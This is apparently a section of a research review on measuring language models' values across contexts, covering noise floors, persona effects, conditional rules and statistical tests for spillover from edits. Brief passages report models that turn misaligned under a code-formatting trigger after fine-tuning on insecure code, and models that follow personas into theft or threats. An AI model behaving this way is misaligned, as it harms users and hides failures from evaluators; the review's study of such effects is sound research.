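These results also show the risk of measuring the noise floor on a single model, as Trhlik and colleagues did. The median ratio was 1.14 for GPT-4o but 0.00 for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family given the same prompts. It also ranged from 0.00 for the questions that measure autonomy to 1.38 for the question about abortion. For a question on religion, replacing "the role of God" with the survey's original wording reduced the median from 1.45 to 0.95. A noise floor measured on Llama's opinions of countries is therefore an unreliable estimate of the noise in Claude's utilities.

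### Divorce, unemployment and earlier answers

Life events seem more likely than a tone of voice to give a model reasons to answer differently. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) told models that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had been through one of six events, such as a marriage or a job loss. The models then completed a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits.

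The shifts were large for trait scores that can run up to 60. In a divorce scenario, GPT-4o-mini scored 10.3 points lower on extraversion and 11.6 points higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or distressed. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 12 points lower on both conscientiousness and agreeableness. Scores without a scenario hardly varied over five trials, so sampling error cannot explain changes of this size. The scenario's wording might explain part of them, and the main text reports no test with several descriptions of the same event. Still, divorce is an obvious reason for distress, and the main changes are in the expected direction.

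The effects of places depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points. When the same model ran in AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents, the score fell by nearly 20 points in several places. The context that matters evidently includes the instructions and earlier steps that such software adds.

Yu and colleagues also assigned GPT-4o-mini a high, medium or low level of each trait before describing the place or event. Describing a place lowered the conscientiousness score by about 1.6 points when the assigned level was high and raised it by 0.9 or more when the level was low. Yu and colleagues concluded that the assigned personality moderates the effect of context, but noise can produce the same pattern. Scores range from 12 to 60, so random answers would average 36. The model scored 55 when the assigned level was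 high and 26 when it was low. If describing a place made 9% of the model's answers random, the high score would fall by about 1.7 points and the low score would rise by about 0.9.

Random answers explain the effect of divorce less well. Divorce raised neuroticism by up to 6.2 points with the low setting and lowered it by 2.7 with the high one, although both scores started about 20 points from the middle. The larger rise suggests that divorce pushed scores upward in addition to any randomness it added.

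Their comparison with people deserves less weight. They conclude that life events often affect models at least ten times as strongly as humans, but the published coefficients are hard to reconcile with the scores. Claude's average coefficient for divorce is only 0.071, compared with 0.051 for humans, even though its scores on several traits changed by more than 12 points.

A context can change the amount of noise as well as the average answer. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 or earlier, asking questions either separately or in one conversation where the model could see its previous answers. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share of items with the same score under three orders of the answer options rose from 12% when questions were asked separately to 59% in one conversation. With three wordings of the options, it rose from 12% to 70%.

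Asking the questions in a single conversation changed the measured personality, most of all in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. If the model is matching its earlier answers, a chance first answer could look like a stable trait, and the measurement would seem more reliable than it is. The order of the questions also mattered considerably for Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers therefore need to measure the noise floor separately in each context.

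### Changed preferences or guesses about the user

A shift above the noise floor is evidence that the model responds to the context, but not that its preferences have changed. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changed preferences from changed guesses about what the user expects. The two are especially hard to separate in the vlog, their clearest case, because the model writes in the first person for someone else to read aloud. It may favour Brazil over Switzerland because Brazil would make a livelier video.

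In Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, choices between pairs of options shifted substantially with who asked and how. The test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about the model's welfare. The shifts could reflect either context dependence or measurement noise.

Trhlik and colleagues argue that their conclusions about context hold whatever causes the shifts. Their warning that a safety test in one context offers limited assurance about another does hold regardless, but the claim in their title that context "reshapes" a model's preferences and values depends on the cause. A model that only guesses what its user wants could give all of these answers without any change in its own preferences.

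## Several perspectives or one rule that responds to context

A model whose answers shift with context by more than the noise floor may still have only one set of values. A doctor might give an adult patient a full prognosis and a frightened child a gentler, partial one. Anyone who knew how she weighs honesty against distress could have predicted both conversations, so one set of values is enough to explain them. A model's answers could likewise vary with context while the rule that produces them stays the same.

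### How one rule produces different answers

Every model trivially has one rule that responds to context, because its weights don't change between conversations and the same prompt always produces the same probabilities, apart from hardware effects. The claim is interesting only if someone can state the rule briefly and use it, for example because the same few features matter by the same amount in every situation.

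Take the invented ratings of painful truths, which averaged 4.25 at the fact-checking desk and 2.25 in the hospice. Suppose the same model averages 3.5 in an ordinary office. One rule fits all three settings:

rating = 3.5 + 0.75 (if the task is to check facts) − 1.25 (if the reader is grieving)

The single rule also predicts a rating of 3.0 in an untested setting, where a fact-checker replies to a bereaved reader. If context instead selects either the fact-checker's outlook or the hospice volunteer's, repeated runs should form two clusters, near 4 and near 2, even if they also average 3.0.

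The two views overlap, because the way context selects a persona is itself a rule. The perspectives view adds that values change together, in bundles. This leads to different expectations:

| Situation | One graded rule | A few perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| A reason gradually becomes stronger | Answers shift gradually | Answers switch when another perspective fits better |
| Two reasons pull in opposite directions | Answers fall in between | Answers form two clusters |
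| A reason bears on only one value | Other values stay the same | Other values change too |

Studies already discussed support both views. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues increased the pressure in their prompts step by step, value scores followed a curve that levelled off. That looks like a graded rule, although an average over many questions can hide sudden switches on single ones. A finding from Kozlowski and colleagues points towards several perspectives. Their conservative persona linked hardness more closely with goodness, though the instruction didn't mention hardness.

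A single tendency can also appear as different behaviour. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that agreeableness, for instance, might lead someone to offer reassurance in one situation and a compromise in another. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for such tendencies inside an 8-billion-parameter model. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions, each with a high-trait and a low-trait reaction to the same situation. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once, to find one feature that separated the two kinds of reaction. The feature for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the 500 high-trait reactions and 31 of the 500 low-trait ones.

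The researchers chose the features partly because they distinguished high-trait from low-trait reactions, so rewritten versions of the same pairs provide stronger evidence. In the rewritten pairs, the conscientiousness feature was active in 349 high-trait and 20 low-trait reactions, but the gap between high-trait and low-trait reactions for neuroticism fell from 274 to 151. A model may therefore represent what diverse conscientious acts have in common, although recognising conscientiousness in a text is different from acting on a rule about when to be conscientious.

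### If–then profiles in people

Psychologists arrived at the idea of a conditional rule while debating whether traits or situations explain behaviour. Walter Mischel criticised broad traits in 1968. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995), he and Yuichi Shoda proposed that what stays constant in a person whose behaviour varies is a pattern of if–then relations: if A happens she does X, but if B happens she does Y.

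Over six weeks at a summer camp, observers recorded how each child behaved in five recurring situations: being teased or approached by another child, and being praised, warned or punished by an adult. One girl might lash out when other children tease her but accept warnings from adults, while another might ignore teasing but lash out at adults. If their average aggression were the same, someone who treated the differences between situations as noise would regard the girls as alike.

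A researcher can test whether a profile is stable by dividing the occasions into two halves and correlating the child's profile in one half with the profile in the other. The profile has to show how the child differs from other children in each situation, because teasing provokes almost everyone, and raw profiles would correlate even if no child had a distinctive rule. Mischel and Shoda reported that many children's profiles of verbal aggression recurred, though some were much more stable than others.

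If every language model is gentler with grieving readers, a gentle answer shows little about any one model. A developer who only wants to predict behaviour can rely on this shared tendency, but a claim about a particular model's values must be based on how its responses differ from those of other models.

William Fleeson gave another account of stability in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), concluding that a trait is a distribution of momentary states with a characteristic centre and spread. Several times a day for two to three weeks, participants in three studies reported how they were behaving at that moment. A typical participant showed nearly every level of every Big Five trait, being talkative at some times and withdrawn at others. Yet people's averages over one part of the period matched their averages over another almost perfectly.

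People whose extraversion varied more also reacted more strongly to situations that invite extraversion, so their variation was partly a response to the situation. This is better evidence for a rule than a stable distribution, which can arise without one, as in repeated rolls of a die.

### The Reddit study and its noise

More recently, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's variation depends on context. For *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, they collected 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, with three posts from different forums for each user. They extracted psychological cues from each post, once with word lists and once with GPT-4o. GPT-4o then used each set of cues to complete questionnaires as if it were the post's author, which gave scores on 26 scales, including the Big Five and Schwartz's ten values. Between 72% and 74% of the variance was within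 persons, and the rest was between them.

Harry and colleagues model a score as a combination of a stable trait, a momentary state and measurement error, but their within-person share combines the last two. They give three reasons to think that this share isn't mostly noise. It was nearly the same for all 26 scales, both methods of extraction gave similar results, and the differences between forums made sense. For example, posts in a forum about suicide scored higher on neuroticism, and posts about personal finance scored higher on security and achievement.

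The first two reasons are weak. The researchers acknowledge that with only three posts per person, sampling error inflates the differences between people's averages. A short calculation shows how much this could matter. If T is the variance of stable differences between people and E is all other variance, the variance of three-post averages is T + E/3. An analyst who mistakes this for the variance between people will report:

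between-person share = (T + E/3) / (T + E/3 + E)

If the scores are completely random, T is zero and the formula gives 25%. Noise alone could therefore produce a result close to the reported one, and it would do so for every scale and with either method.

Two of the same researchers, Harry and Feng (2026), later reported in *Personas Are Not People* that after correcting for this bias, differences between people account for about 1% of the variance in the Big Five scores. They also note that the 72–74% estimate did not remove measurement noise. Almost all the variance is thus within persons, but nobody knows how much of it reflects a change of state. The share may be small, because the two extraction methods' scores for the same scale correlated at only 0.06 on average. If both methods had measured the author's state, their scores should have agreed better about which posts were anxious.

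The differences between forums are better evidence that context matters, but they are averages over many people. To test for if–then rules, researchers would need to observe the same person at least twice in each kind of situation, but these data contain only one post per person per forum. The 72–74% figure should not serve as a benchmark for how much a model's values may vary.

Harry and Feng also had Claude Haiku 4.5 play these users. When the prompt gave the model a fixed profile and mentioned the forum, differences between the simulated users accounted for 80% of the variation in its trait ratings. The profile evidently affected the ratings much more than the forum did.

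### Values that recur in real conversations

Records of how people use language models are a rough counterpart to the summer camp. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues took a random sample of 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers called for judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the replies in 91% of the original sample. The same model then labelled the values that Claude's replies stated or implied, and the researchers counted 3,307 different labels.

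A few values appeared everywhere, most often helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Huang and colleagues measured how evenly each value was spread across tasks by dividing the standard deviation of its frequency by the average. Transparency was the most even at 1.23, followed by helpfulness at 1.30. A ratio above 1 means that the standard deviation exceeds the average, so even these values varied a lot between tasks. Rare values also look uneven by chance. Random scatter alone gives a ratio of about 1 for a value that occurs, on average, once per task, and about 2 for a value that occurs once in every four tasks.

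Other values depended on the task. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" disproportionately in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in conversations about the ethics of technology. Claude's values also varied with those the user expressed. When users expressed values, Claude repeated one of them in 20.1% of supportive exchanges but only 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. When users valued deception, Claude tended to respond with honesty and harm prevention.

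One rule could account for most of this: help the user competently, attend to whatever the topic puts at risk, and oppose harmful aims. It would lead a model to express "historical accuracy" in one conversation and "healthy boundaries" in another without any change of character. The common values also fit the view that a model contains several perspectives, if a single assistant persona took part in nearly all the conversations. But the variation among ordinary tasks would then have occurred within that persona, with little contribution from the others.

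The labels may exaggerate how much values vary between contexts. "Historical accuracy" is unlikely to appear in advice about a marriage, but "accuracy" could appear both there and in answers about history. The researchers' classification also has separate labels for patient autonomy, team autonomy and learner autonomy, which a broader label would count as one value. Counts of labels also don't measure priorities. A model might mention honesty and kindness equally often in two tasks but sacrifice honesty in one and kindness in the other. That reversal would matter more for choosing between the two views than a difference in how often each label applies.

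### What a character keeps from the model

If a model has one rule that responds to context, some of it should remain when the model plays someone else. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ANIMASK* with 40 works of fiction and six models. They stopped each story partway through, described its characters in detailed personas, and let a model play the characters from there. At 3,846 points where a character made a consequential choice, they removed the persona but kept the character's name, location and factual memories in the prompt, then asked the model to choose again.

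A judge model classified every action by how hard the character pushed: yield, hold, press, oppose or cross a line. It also labeled which of these levels the persona supported. On three choices in four, the model's action without the persona was already at a level the persona supported. The persona demonstrably changed the level on fewer than one choice in five. Where the model and the persona diverged, the model was usually more cautious. On about one choice in six, it held back where the persona would have pressed on.

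As a result, only seven of the 240 stories ended with a goal achieved. The most common ending was a standstill in which characters kept their goals and waited. The characters still remembered who they were. In interviews during the stories, average scores for their knowledge, relationships and traits stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100.

The researchers describe each choice with a working formula:

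probability of an action ∝ persona's support for it × model's willingness to do it

Suppose a persona gives pressing on a weight of 0.8 and holding back 0.2, while the model's own weights are the reverse. Multiplying the two sets of weights gives 0.16 for each option, so the character presses on only half the time. The persona selection model instead adds up the probabilities of different personas, so the assistant's caution would appear only in runs where the assistant takes over from the character. Caution that affects recognisable characters in 40 different stories fits multiplication better, and multiplication amounts to one rule that takes the persona as an input.

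A weakness in the experiment favours this conclusion. Removing the persona at one point leaves the earlier story in place, including what the character has said and done. A model could infer the character from that record and act accordingly, so some choices credited to the model's default may come from the persona. The five levels are also coarse, so two very different actions can both count as "hold".

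Personas could also override caution. When a persona called for wrongdoing, such as theft or a threat, the character went along with it in four out of five choices with five of the six models. A rule with a fixed limit on behaviour would not allow that. The model's default therefore looks like a tendency to wait and see, which a sufficiently clear persona can overcome.

### Why any set of answers fits some rule

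The studies so far describe patterns that one rule could produce. That condition is easy to meet, because some rule fits any finite set of answers. A researcher who tests 50 contexts can always write a rule with 50 clauses, one for each context. That rule will match the data perfectly even if the model answered at random, but it can't predict the answer in a 51st context.

The claim that a model follows one rule that responds to context is easier to test if the rule has to be simple. Suppose a researcher orders ten contexts by how distressed the reader is and records whether the model recommends telling the truth in each. There are 1,024 possible patterns of yes and no. If a rule can treat each context separately, every pattern fits some rule. But only 11 patterns fit a rule that recommends the truth up to some level of distress and not beyond it. Random answers would fit such a rule about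 1% of the time, so it is informative if the model's answers do.

The other safeguard is prediction, which also works for rules too complicated to state. The researcher fits a rule to the answers from some contexts, then uses it, without changing it, to predict answers to new questions and answers in contexts she left out. Predicting answers to new questions in familiar contexts is the easier test, because the model may treat all questions in a context alike. The rule also has to predict better than simpler methods, such as using the model's overall average, which is the prediction to make if differences between contexts are noise, or the average answer of other models in the same context, which corresponds to comparing a child with the rest of the camp.

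Successful prediction would not rule out several perspectives, since a model that reliably switches between two personas is also predictable. To compare the two views, a researcher would need to fit a graded rule and a small set of perspectives to the same answers, with the same number of adjustable parameters, and see which predicts better. If no rule fitted to a reasonable number of contexts predicted the model's answers in the next one, describing the model as following a stable rule would have no practical use, even though its fixed weights guarantee that such a rule exists.

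### Preferences on a seven-step ladder

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) applied a test of this kind in *Incoherent Values?* to the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues had measured. They cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs for the objection that a utility function can always be fitted to a set of choices. They argue that a real preference should extend to new cases, so a model that prefers one outcome to another should still prefer the first when it is improved.

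They built 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an outcome that differ in one respect. One ladder, for instance, could run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. They then compared every rung with 30 unrelated outcomes, asking each question 20 times, half of them with the options swapped. Each pairing of a ladder with an unrelated outcome gives a curve of seven win rates. The main score, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never fall from one rung to the next. It averaged 59.5% over 16 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

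When choosing between two rungs of the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The reversals appeared only when the rungs were compared with something else. A model could pick rung 5 over rung 4 in a direct comparison, yet pick rung 4 over an unrelated outcome more often than it picked rung 5 over that same outcome.

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the models' values are less coherent than earlier work suggested, but strict monotonicity is a difficult score to interpret. A curve that never falls may also never rise. A model that always chose the unrelated outcome would score 100% without responding to the ladder at all. The share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend therefore gives useful additional information:

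| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant upward trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, without reasoning | 71.9% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano, without reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 base model | 10.1% | 87.4% |

Opus has the highest score on the first measure and the lowest on the second, and the researchers note that its average curves are very flat. Part of its apparent coherence may come from choices so one-sided that improving the outcome didn't change them. The base model probably scored low because the researchers read its probabilities directly instead of counting choices, so a dip of a thousandth was enough to fail a curve. Nemotron does well on both measures and is the strongest evidence for a consistent rule.

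The prediction test supports a rule more clearly. For each ladder, the researchers fitted a simple formula to 80% of the pairings of a rung with an unrelated outcome:

log odds of choosing the ladder's outcome = α + β · (rung − 4) + γ

Here α is the starting level at the middle rung, β is the effect of moving up one rung, and γ allows for how attractive the unrelated outcome is. They used the formula to predict the remaining 20%. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome and one in which it didn't, the formula assigned the higher probability to the first 91.8% of the time. With the rungs shuffled, this fell to 66.4%. The rungs helped significantly in about 95% of ladders.

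The models' choices mostly follow the direction of the ladder, but the exact order of neighbouring rungs is unreliable. This is enough for a rough rule, which would predict that a model is more likely to choose an excellent generator over some third outcome than to choose a poor generator over it, but not whether a small improvement would change a close choice. The researchers acknowledge that some of the reversals may occur because neighbouring rungs are hard to tell apart.

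Reasoning before answering raised strict monotonicity in all three sizes of GPT-5.4, most of all in the smallest, from 25.3% to 58.2%. It lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. Without reasoning, scores averaged 68% for ladders about life and species but 38% for those about personal freedom. The researchers take this difference as evidence against simple noise and suggest that the models reproduce human disagreement about contested subjects. But there were only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom, so a few unusual ladders could account for the gap. Life-and-death outcomes may also win or lose every comparison, which produces flat curves that pass the monotonicity test.

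None of these questions had a surrounding task or persona. The held-out pairings were new, but they used the same ladders, unrelated outcomes and context. The results show that a rule can hold across outcomes, but not whether it holds across contexts.

### Predicting new questions and reworded prompts

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair made up of a base model and the same model after further training. They changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how the change affected the model's choice between two answers. The 57 attributes they tested included demographics, values and daily habits.

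They measured each effect in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of answer A divided by the probability of answer B. A *gain* is the number by which training multiplies an effect:

effect after training ≈ gain × effect in the base model

If higher risk tolerance shifts the log odds by 0.4 in the base model and 0.8 in the trained model, the gain is 2. For a new question with a shift of 0.3 in the base model, the predicted shift after training is 0.6.

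Training might simply make a model more responsive to every persona, in which case one gain would be enough for all attributes. Zhou and colleagues compared this account with one that had a separate gain for each of 57 attributes in each of three kinds of task, 171 in total. They fitted both on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. They measured improvement in points, where one point is a reduction in squared error equal to 1% of the total squared size of the effects.

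The separate gains predicted slightly better in six of the seven pairs. The improvement was 3.1 points in OLMo-3 and 1.3 in Qwen2.5, but close to zero in Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2. Only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 did it remain significant under the strictest analysis. In OLMo-3, training strengthened 157 of the 171 effects but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. Training had therefore changed the persona effects unevenly, and in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 some of this unevenness carried over to questions the researchers had not used.

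The pattern of gains carried over less well to new prompts. The researchers took the pattern from one set of prompts, adjusted only its overall strength, and applied it to prompts with different wording. In all six pairs tested, gains fitted to the new prompts predicted significantly better than the old pattern. In three of them, the old pattern did significantly worse than a single gain for all attributes.

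The problem was easy to miss because the old and new gains correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. These correlations were uncentred, meaning they were calculated without first subtracting the average gain. Suppose three attributes have gains of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 under one prompt and 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8 under another. The order of the attributes has reversed, but the uncentred correlation is still 0.99 because all the gains are close to 2. When Zhou and colleagues subtracted the average gain, their correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

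The result is limited evidence about a conditional rule because gains are not values. A gain of 2 for risk tolerance means that training doubled the attribute's effect, but it does not indicate which answer the model favours. The predictions for new questions also relied on the base model's answers to those questions, so the relation that generalised was between two versions of a model. A rule about values would have to predict the trained model's answer from the situation alone.

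For the same reason, the loss after rewording doesn't show that the models' values changed. But it does undermine arguing for a stable rule by finding a pattern under one set of prompts and assuming it holds under others. A further comparison, which left out the base models, tested that assumption more directly. The researchers carried each trained model's persona effects from one prompt to another unchanged. After rewording, a fresh fit predicted better than the carried-over effects in all six models.

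Other changes weakened the patterns less. When only the worked examples in the prompt changed, the old pattern still outperformed a single gain in four of six pairs. In a separate study of 16 attributes, patterns also remained useful across prompts set in five countries. If the gains reflected a rule about values, one would expect the opposite, with wording having little effect and the country possibly having a large one. This may be partly because the new wording also changed the perspective from which the model answered, which could count as a change of context.

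## How each view defines the effect of an edit

Someone who thinks a model has one stable value will average an edit's effect over contexts, while someone who thinks it has several perspectives will measure the effect separately in each context. They can disagree about whether the edit changed anything even when they look at the same answers from before and after it.

### Three quantities

For a value scored from 0 to 100, the effect of an edit can mean any of these:

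effect in context c = mean after − mean before

average effect = sum over contexts of w(c) × effect in context c

departure of context c = effect in context c − average effect

Here w(c) is the share of the model's use in context c, so the weights add up to 1. If the edit did not target the value, the first quantity is the spillover in that context.

Suppose a developer edits a model so that it flatters users less. She also measures its respect for users' right to make their own decisions, a value she did not mean to change, in four equally common contexts. All the numbers are invented.

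| Context | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office emails | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Tutoring | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| Medical advice | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Financial advice | 74 | 62 | −12 |
| Average | 65 | 65 | 0 |

The average effect is zero, so each context's departure from the average equals the effect in that context. The average depends on each context's share of use. If financial advice made up 15% of use and medical advice 5%, the average effect would be −1.2.

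She wrote 20 paraphrases for each context and ran each one five times. The standard deviation is 6 between phrasings and 5 between runs. If she wrote new paraphrases after the edit, the standard error of the effect in one context is:

√( 2 · [ 6²/20 + 5²/(20·5) ] ) = √( 2 · [1.8 + 0.25] ) ≈ 2.0

The changes of +12 and −12 are about six standard errors from zero, so wording and sampling could hardly have produced them.

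### What each view would report

On the noise view, each context gives one imperfect reading of the same value, so the effect of an edit is the average change across contexts. The uncertainty comes from the spread between contexts, and before the edit the four context means have a standard deviation of 10.5. If the developer assumes the same spread after the edit, the standard error of the average change is √(10.5²/4 + 10.5²/4) ≈ 7.4. It falls to 5.6 if she uses the smaller spread she observed after the edit, and to 4.9 if she compares each context with itself before and after the edit. She finds no spillover by any of these calculations.

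Treating context as a fixed facet would not change that conclusion if she still reported only the average. The standard error of the average would fall to 1.0, but the average would still be zero.

The noise view implies a test she could run. If the edit had the same effect everywhere, the four measured effects would differ only through wording and sampling. The sum of their squared departures from the average is 288, and dividing it by the squared standard error, which is 4.1, gives about 70. Noise alone would produce a value above 7.8 only 5% of the time. The average is therefore a poor summary of this edit, even for someone who began with the noise view.

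On the perspectives view, she should report all four effects. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) does this for steering by estimating how much the answers change as the steering gets stronger, separately for each variation of a scenario. An edit measured only with the bare question might have quite a different effect in other contexts, since the bare question produced the second most divergent rankings of the five contexts in the utility experiment by Trhlik and colleagues.

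Someone who holds this view would also want to know whether the edit changed a perspective or only how often the model adopts it. Suppose that one perspective scores 76 on respect for users' decisions and another, more protective one scores 60. If the first produces seven in eight answers about money, the mean is 74. An edit that reverses the proportions lowers the mean to 62, and so does one that keeps the proportions but lowers both perspectives' scores by 12 points. The scores of individual answers can distinguish these cases. They stay clustered near 76 and 60 if only the proportions change, but move to about 64 and 48 if the perspectives themselves change.

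If a single conditional rule produces the answers, the effect of the edit is the change in that rule. Before the edit, the model scored about 68 in ordinary tasks, 18 points lower on medical advice and 6 points higher on financial advice. Afterwards, it scored 6 points lower on both kinds of advice than in ordinary tasks. The edit may have taught the model to treat all high-stakes decisions alike. If so, it should also score about 62 on legal advice. Four contexts are too few to establish such a rule, but the developer can test this prediction.

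Those who think the test creates the values would ask whether the change depends on the questions. An edit that reduces flattery might also make a model less inclined to agree with statements. Suppose that agreement indicates respect for the user's decisions in the financial questions, but disagreement does in the medical ones. A drop in agreement would then lower the financial score and raise the medical one, as in the table, even if the model's attitude to users had not changed. On this view, the developer should report the change separately for each question format and call it spillover in a value only if the formats show the same change. Using the same mix of positively and negatively worded questions in every context would rule out this explanation.

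### A large change in a rare context

An average can also hide a large change that nothing cancels out, if the change affects only a few prompts. If an edit lowers a score by 40 points in 1% of prompts and has no other effect, the average falls by 0.4. An edit that lowers the score by 0.4 on every prompt reduces the average by the same amount, but probably nobody would notice it. In a product with ten million conversations a month, the first edit would seriously affect 100,000 of them.

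Random sampling could easily miss the affected context, since a sample of 100 conversations has a 37% chance of containing none from it. The developer could instead test the rare context as thoroughly as the common ones and apply its 1% weight only when she calculates the average. With 20 paraphrases and five runs, the standard error in that context would again be about 2 points, and a 40-point drop would be obvious.

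An evaluator has to suspect that a context matters before she can test it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of harmless conversations and insecure code. When insecure code made up one-fifth of the mixture, the models gave misaligned answers to standard questions at most about 2% of the time. When the system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rates on the same questions were 22% and 31%.

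### Finding spillover by chance

Testing many contexts creates the opposite risk, which is finding effects that don't exist. If an edit changes nothing and a researcher tests 20 contexts at the 5% level, she has a 64% chance of at least one significant result, assuming the tests are independent. If she measures ten values in each context, she can expect about ten false findings among the 200 tests.

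The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For the 20 contexts in the example, this raises the smallest significant change from about 4 points to 6.1. For 200 tests it would be 7.4, so adding contexts has fairly little effect on a search for changes of 40 points. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits a broad search for spillover. Trhlik and colleagues used it when comparing ranks.

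Running an unchanged model twice shows whether the error rate is right. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) did this for 40 combinations of model and settings. In a test of self-interest, which measured whether models decline resources or influence beyond what a task needs, the two runs differed significantly for two of the 40 combinations, the number expected at a 5% threshold.

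Some apparent effects also disappear when researchers compare them with the effect of a rewording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Compared to What?* that switching a patient's gender changed a model's answers to 14.9% of medical questions, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. They then re-examined a study that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style in medical prompts. With paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and a 5% threshold would produce about six by chance. The same method still detected a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

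The share of answers that change does not show the direction of the change. If a gender switch moved 15% of answers towards less treatment, while paraphrases moved 14% in no consistent direction, the shares would be similar but only the first would be a bias. Yang and colleagues therefore also estimate signed effects. An edit study needs them too, because otherwise the developer in the example would learn that two contexts changed by 12 points, but not that they changed in opposite directions.

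### When many personas share one phrasing

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help if each test underestimates the noise. Helm and Priebe (2026) describe this error in market research with simulated customers in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*. An A/B test compares two versions of something, such as two advertisements. In their test, a language model plays many shoppers of different ages, occupations and incomes, and says whether each would be interested in a product.

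The researcher presents each message in several paraphrases to allow for the effects of wording. All the shoppers see the same paraphrases, so one that happens to sound appealing can sway many of them at once. The usual tests for paired data, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, assume that the shoppers are independent. They therefore count the effect of one appealing paraphrase as dozens of independent preferences, and adding shoppers makes the error worse.

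Helm and Priebe propose a permutation test that treats the paraphrase, rather than the shopper, as the unit of evidence:

1. For each paraphrase, average the answers to message A over all shoppers and runs, and subtract the average for message B.
2. Average these differences over the paraphrases.
3. Reverse the sign of each paraphrase's difference at random and calculate the average again. Repeat this many times.
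4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

If the two messages are equally appealing, it doesn't matter which one is labeled A, so the reversed averages show how large a gap the phrasings could produce by chance. Acharyya and Priebe (2025) had already argued in *Testing for LLM response differences* that a test should count variation between equivalent phrasings as part of "no difference".

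Helm and Priebe tried the procedure on ten models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 100 invented shoppers. To measure false positives, they divided 50 paraphrases of a wish to buy sneakers into two groups and compared the groups. Any preference between them was an effect of phrasing. With 50 shoppers, five or ten paraphrases and five or ten runs, the sign test showed a significant preference in 31% to 72% of samples, depending on the model and design, while the permutation test showed one in 2% to 8%. These figures exclude the smallest Qwen model, which always answered yes. In some larger designs, the usual tests gave false positives more than 80% of the time.

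In the comparison of sneakers with boots, adding paraphrases helped detect preferences much more than adding runs did. With 50 shoppers, the permutation test detected a preference in the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model in 49% of samples with 5 paraphrases and 20 runs. With 20 paraphrases and 5 runs, which requires the same number of queries, it detected one in every sample. For the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, the same change raised detection from 16% to 67%.

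Part of this improvement comes from a limit of the test. Five paraphrases allow only 32 combinations of signs. Even if all five differences favour the same product, the all-positive and all-negative combinations both give an average just as extreme, so the exact p-value is at least 2/32, or 6.25%, which is above 5%. Helm and Priebe sample the combinations at random, so their estimated p-value sometimes falls below 5% by chance. An exact test at the 5% level needs at least six paraphrases, contrary to their claim that adding enough shoppers guarantees detection with any number of paraphrases.

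The procedure also works for edits if the unedited model replaces message A and the edited model replaces message B. In the developer's example, she would calculate one difference for each of the 20 paraphrases in a context, which allows over a million combinations of signs. If a paraphrase appears in several contexts, its sign should change in all of them together, because an odd phrase could affect them all.

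### Using the same prompts before and after

In Helm and Priebe's equations, both messages in a pair have the same phrasing effect, so subtracting one answer from the other would cancel it, and the sign test would not produce the false positives they report. The problem appears in their sneaker experiment because the two groups contain different phrasings. A researcher who studies an edit can avoid much of this problem by asking the original and edited models exactly the same questions.

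Such *paired prompts* also reduce the standard error. If the effects of the phrasings before and after the edit correlate at ρ, the standard error in one context becomes:

√( 2 · [ 6²(1 − ρ)/20 + 5²/(20·5) ] )

With a correlation of 0.8, it falls from 2.0 to 1.1. Wording effects do not cancel completely, because an edit can change how a model reacts to a phrase. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing questions and averaging repeated answers can let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could.

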